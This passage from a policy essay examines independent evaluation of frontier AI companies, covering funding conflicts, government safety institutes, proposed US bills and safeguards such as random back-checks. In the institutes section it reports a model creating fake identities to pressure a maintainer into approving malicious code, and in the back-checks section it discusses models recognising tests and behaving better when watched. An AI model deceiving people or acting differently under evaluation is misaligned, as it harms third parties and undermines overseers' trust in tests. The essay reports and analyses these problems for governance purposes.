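This check can catch gross cheating but not a small advantage. A model that can solve a quarter of the problems would solve 12 or 13 out of 50 on average, but chance would often move its score by six percentage points in either direction. Scores of 60% on the known problems and 25% on the held-back ones would therefore look very suspicious, while scores of 30% and 25% would not.

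When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch tested it independently and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, probably with much more computing power, on an earlier set of problems, so the lower score does not prove that the December figure was dishonest. But Epoch's test was a better guide to the product customers could buy.

Epoch now discloses OpenAI's ownership and how much of the benchmark OpenAI can see. It has promised to tell contributors more clearly who is funding their work. These improvements required little of Epoch. The secrecy of the original contract did more damage than the payment. If Epoch had named its funder from the start, mathematicians could have decided for themselves whether to take part, and readers could have judged the 25% score with that in mind.

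### Two government institutes

Government testers do not need money from AI companies. In November 2023, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models.

The British institute belongs to the government's technology department. It is by far the larger of the two, with a budget of about £66 million a year as of 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

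On the same day, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. That July it signed another with OpenAI that also covered investment in Britain. A government that wants data centres and better public services from a company has its own reason not to embarrass it, much as a sports ministry may not want its likely medallists to fail a drug test. No evidence has emerged that this has affected the institute's findings.

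The institute has no legal power of its own to demand models, so companies hand them over voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release, five months after they had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on such tests. Cooperation later improved, and both institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release that autumn.

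The British institute was still testing Anthropic's strongest models in 2026. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during one test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The incident showed why outside testing is useful, but the institute then had to investigate the consequences of its own test. It said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

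The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Its initial funding in 2024 was $10 million. That August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release.

In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a shift from regulation to helping American companies compete. The center kept its voluntary agreements but also took on assessing foreign models, and that autumn it published a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. That evaluation is weak evidence of how the center would treat an American model, because an American government may be more willing to accept criticism of a Chinese one.

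Its leadership has been unsettled too. The first director left in February 2025, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported the following year that Chris Fall was to take over. Political appointees cut the audit overseer's budget, and they can also redirect the center, even if no company asks them to.

By October 2026 the White House had also obtained pledges from AI companies to work with independent auditors or evaluators, in what it calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of keeping that pledge. But the companies choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms, so the accord gave the government's own testers no more power to insist on access.

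Both institutes depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, though not for their budgets. A national anti-doping agency can test an athlete at home without asking her federation, because anti-doping rules require her to cooperate. A government institute has no equivalent right to test an unreleased model, even if it suspects a problem.

### Does criticism cost an evaluator its access?

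A company can allow an evaluation but weaken it by giving the testers too little time. In April 2025, METR said it had been given relatively little time to test o3 and another new OpenAI model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. With a few more weeks, METR might have found abilities or bad behaviour that it missed. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. A company racing to release a model will be short of time itself, so it may set a short deadline without any bad motive.

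Companies can also decide which results the public hears about. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI wrote that it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". Its testers at that time included METR, Apollo and both government institutes. If a tester has no right to publish its own findings, the company can withhold an awkward one by deciding that it is not relevant.

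METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. So far, companies seem to have given it further access after critical findings. METR published a critical review of Anthropic's February report in May, and by October METR staff had desks in Anthropic's offices. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, also found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents until July 2026. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected systems in use. It did not hire another tester in METR's place, and has provisionally agreed to let METR test the monitoring again.

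This record is encouraging, but METR is unusually well known, and a company that dropped it after a bad review would attract attention. A smaller evaluator would have less protection. No one knows how many evaluators asked for access and never got it, or softened a sentence so a company would invite them back.

Companies may also be more open on some subjects than others. In early 2026 METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against the companies' wishes. All four gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more in November, when METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research was moving. That pace is a closely guarded commercial secret, and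 outsiders would also need to know it if governments wanted to slow AI development.

Publishing evaluators' findings does not make a company act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators get too little access or companies give their findings little weight. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. If Transluce's first findings are unfavourable, the terms of the second assessment will show whether OpenAI is still willing to let it investigate further.

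## Which safeguards would carry over to AI auditors and safety institutes?

Several governments have begun to require outside checks on AI companies, so evaluators may soon depend less on the companies' goodwill. But most of the new laws and bills still let a company choose its evaluator and pay it directly. Legislators could easily add some of the safeguards that other overseers have tried, but some would be harder to apply to AI.

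### What the laws and proposals require

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made three quite different proposals between June and November 2026. Under the first, a framework for federal regulation, companies would hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also wanted a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the most lenient evaluator.

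The bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress by October was weaker. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, but self-certification is hard to reconcile with a system for rating and assigning evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise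 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, setting out five principles for legislation, including compulsory testing and evaluators inside the companies. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the testers would be government agencies or "third-party organizations they license". Neither Stanton nor Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports any rule about who would choose or pay the testers.

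The main rival bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows. It would create two kinds of check. A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. A company that has spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. (Both rules also have revenue thresholds, which Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists.)

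*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let a company pay its annual auditor, but the payment could not depend on the audit's result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers and write the rules on their funding and conflicts of interest.

Three states passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. Illinois requires annual independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced models. California is creating a register of AI auditors and has told a state agency to convene working groups on standards. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

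The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies with the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 explains how to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and cannot find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

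| Law or proposal | Who pays the evaluator | Who picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The company, apparently | An assignment system |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October 2026 | The company may pay | The company, from evaluators that certify themselves |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | No rule reported | No rule reported |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The company may pay | The company |
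| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Left to regulations | The company, from licensed bodies |
| EU code of practice | The company, in practice | The company |
| Illinois law | The company, presumably | The company, presumably |
| California and Virginia laws | Standards still to come | Standards still to come |

### A levy on AI companies

The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, recovers nearly all its budget through fees on the industry, and a utility cannot withhold its fee because it disliked an inspection. AI companies could fund their evaluators in the same way. The FRONTIER Act includes part of such a system. Companies would have to pay a fee or face a penalty of $10,000 a day, but the fee would cover only the cost of keeping a register of companies.

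A modest levy could raise enough money. A company that only just met the bill's $10 billion threshold would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. A 0.5% levy would raise about $17 million a year from one such company and $83 million from five, roughly the annual budget of the British AI Security Institute.

But if the levy is based on spending, the overseer could lose income by persuading a company to stop a training run, because the company may then spend less. Basing the levy on average spending over the previous three years would soften this effect. A levy on a handful of companies is also less stable than the one that thousands of public companies pay to fund American audit inspections. If two AI companies merged or one moved abroad, the others might object to making up the difference.

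A levy also needs protection from political appointees, as the SEC's cuts to the American audit overseer's budget showed. Fixing the budget for several years would help, as would the tennis review panel's rule that the old budget continues if funders reject a new one. In AI, however, the old budget could soon be much too small. If testing work grew by 50% a year, an overseer with a frozen budget would have about a fifth as much money per task after four years. The budget would therefore have to rise with the workload, unlike the US Center for SafeSport's fixed payment.

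### Choosing the evaluator

Given the results in Gujarat and Italy, the case for no longer letting AI companies choose their own evaluators is at least as strong as the case for a levy. A government agency could draw each company's evaluator at random from a licensed pool. Judging by Anthropic's June framework, at least one company could accept something like this.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to choose one and buy its services. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting goals set by the government. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the outcome, but competition could produce better tests than a slow government office would. The scheme works only if the government can tell whether a cheap regulator is effective or just lenient. The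 leaked bill would not even let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators.

Randomly assigning evaluators to companies would be difficult at first because few evaluators are qualified. Suppose an agency has licensed eight. Two have sold services to the company, a rival owns part of another, and two are too busy. That leaves three, and a company that can reject evaluators on security grounds may be able to get the one it wants. The government could reduce this problem by doing the security checks itself.

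Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. They concluded that requiring audits would not by itself make AI companies accountable, because much depends on how the audit system works. They proposed a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit, and a board to oversee the auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary would do part of that board's job.

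### Checking the evaluator's work

Random back-checks are the safeguard with the best evidence behind them. For AI, a second team could repeat a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, without telling the evaluator beforehand which ones. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, but these would not be random, and the bill does not require a different verifier to carry them out.

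A back-check also needs good records. Without them, the second team may test something different from the first, as Epoch AI did when it tried to check OpenAI's score for o3. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late if companies do not keep records as events happen. The law could require AI companies to keep copies of their models, test settings and logs, much as anti-doping laboratories store samples.

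Even with perfect records, two honest teams can get different results. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts, and each team makes 1,000 attempts. Each team has a 37% chance of never seeing the behaviour (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so there is a 46% chance that only one team sees it. A regulator that paid evaluators to agree with the back-checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would have to allow for differences due to chance.

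A more serious problem is that both teams can be wrong in the same way, because an AI model, unlike a factory chimney, might behave better when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the second team will confirm the first team's mistake. Back-checks would still catch a lazy or dishonest evaluator, but evaluators also need records of how models behave in ordinary use.

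The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers another reason to be accurate. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. The rule is sensible, but disasters are rare, so a lenient verifier could work for years without being found out. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Small organisations might refuse the work without this protection, but it removes one reason to be careful.

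### Protecting the people in charge

The head of an AI overseer would need a fixed term and written grounds for dismissal, given how FIFA's ethics chairs and the leaders of the American audit overseer lost their posts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the under secretary who licenses verifiers. Without such protection, the under secretary could be dismissed for licensing a verifier that a favoured company disliked. But in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for members of the audit overseer's board, which may limit the protection Congress can provide.

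Private evaluators need protection from losing their contracts. The SEC requires public companies to announce when they change auditors and to disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. A similar rule for AI companies would cost little and make it riskier for them to drop an evaluator that criticizes them.

AI companies can also reward evaluators with jobs. An American audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. A similar waiting period for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make evaluation work less attractive to experts, and AI companies already pay much more than nonprofits can.

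### The right to publish

Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledged in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The same problem arises when an outside evaluator writes the report but the company can redact it.

Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would send their reports to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not tone down the government's copy. The company would publish a version without its trade secrets and other sensitive details, and would have to explain the redactions. If the under secretary, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the under secretary would review it and could read the original. The bill does not give the verifier the same right to request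 a review, although the verifier would know best what was missing.

Such a review would have made METR's November assessment of Anthropic easier to trust. A complete right to publish would be unwise, though, because details of a model's biological knowledge could help an attacker. An evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions and to say when important evidence is missing. An official should read the material that isn't published.

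*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance to show readers how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. With such a scale, a company could not present a six-week visit as equivalent to permanent access.

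People who have no contract with an organization expose many of its flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, calls for a standard way to report flaws and legal protection for outsiders who look for them in good faith. Journalists and informants exposed most of the doping scandals without needing an agreement with a federation.

### Who can stop a dangerous model?

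Peach Bottom's operators changed their behavior only after the NRC shut down the plant's reactors. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a comparable power. A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed if the risk remained. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

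Anthropic's leaked bill would have required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking an AI model. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the government could block only models that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

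A court would offer some protection against a government trying to punish a company for political reasons, and Hashim thinks Anthropic's experience with the executive branch explains the bill. But a dangerous model could do a lot of harm before a judge ruled. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and the company challenge the order afterwards, which seems better in an emergency.

The European Commission has broader powers. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate one, so the company does not pick its own evaluator. The Commission does not need to show that a disaster is imminent, so it can also act against a company that is merely careless.

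American states could provide a second backstop, much as state and federal supervisors both examine many banks. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on auditing these companies, though state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Amodei now thinks states should be free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress overrides the Illinois law and the federal office then becomes lenient, nobody else will be able to require a stricter audit.

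### How far does the comparison hold?

These safeguards could be less useful in AI than in sport and the older industries, most obviously because there are so few AI companies. The International Testing Agency can lose one of its 80 clients without much damage, but an evaluator with five clients may lose a fifth of its income if one leaves. But a government can afford to watch five companies closely, much as the NRC stations inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant.

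AI auditing has no equivalent of a positive drug test. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Honest experts could disagree completely about that, and a captured one could defend almost any answer. The annual audit would be easier to judge because it checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework, but a company could pass by writing an undemanding one. The bill lets the under secretary set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which would help.

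Financial auditors have to decide whether an error is large enough to matter to investors, and nuclear engineers had to learn to estimate the risk of accidents that had never happened. Overseers in both fields developed standards over decades. AI evaluators may not have that long to develop theirs, and they will have fewer past failures to learn from if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

Much of the evidence AI evaluators need is secret, as it is at banks and nuclear plants. Inspectors there routinely see confidential material and are legally required to protect it. AI evaluators could work under similar duties, so secrecy is a stronger reason to vet them carefully than to refuse them access.

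The speed of change is harder to deal with, because an annual audit may describe models that the company has already replaced. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to report at least every six months, and within seven days if they find that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds. But it covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the law could not be extended to equally dangerous models if companies learned to build them with less computing power.

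There is also no equivalent of the Court of Arbitration for Sport. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could challenge an emergency order in court, but nobody could appeal on the grounds that a verifier had been too lenient. In sport, WADA can appeal against lenient decisions, as it did in Erriyon Knighton's case. The closest substitute would be an order to repeat the assessment, but the under secretary would have to be willing to use it.

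### Government institutes

A government safety institute does not depend on AI companies for money, so it needs protection from ministers more than it needs a levy. The government funding it may want the country's own AI companies to win, just as a sports ministry may want medals. The US government also wants to stay ahead of China, which gives it a respectable reason to overlook problems in an American model.

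Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated American nuclear power. Congress split the two jobs after critics argued that promotion had weakened safety. America's AI testing center sits in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American business, and the FRONTIER Act would put the under secretary there too. Britain's AI institute sits in the technology ministry, which has a similar conflict. Moving both institutes to separate bodies would remove one source of pressure, but each would still need a director with a fixed term, a multi-year budget and the right to publish without a minister's approval.

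None of that would stop companies from refusing to give an institute access to unreleased models. Merlin Stein and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), studied nine auditing systems in other industries and concluded that governments should carry out the most safety-critical tests themselves, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit management and security under public supervision. Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. Brundage and colleagues are more wary of relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise and move too slowly.

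OpenAI published a proposal for regulation in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of it, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private market for it, since there are only about five companies to assess. It also points out that the American center could not block a release under OpenAI's plan. Even with full access to a dangerous model, the center would have to rely on the company to withhold it.

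Institutes could also test models made by companies in one another's countries. A rule like WADA's new one for Olympic host countries could stop an institute from being the only government tester of its own country's models. British officials already test American models before release. Institutes from several countries have also run joint tests, mainly on models that anyone could download. A company may be much less willing to send an unreleased model to several foreign governments, and its own government might forbid it.

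Allied countries could instead place a few of their experts in the home institute's team, where they could see the evidence without taking the model abroad. Those experts would need the right to publish a dissent. A shared institute would go further, but a government that disliked its findings could stop paying, as the United States has done with WADA.
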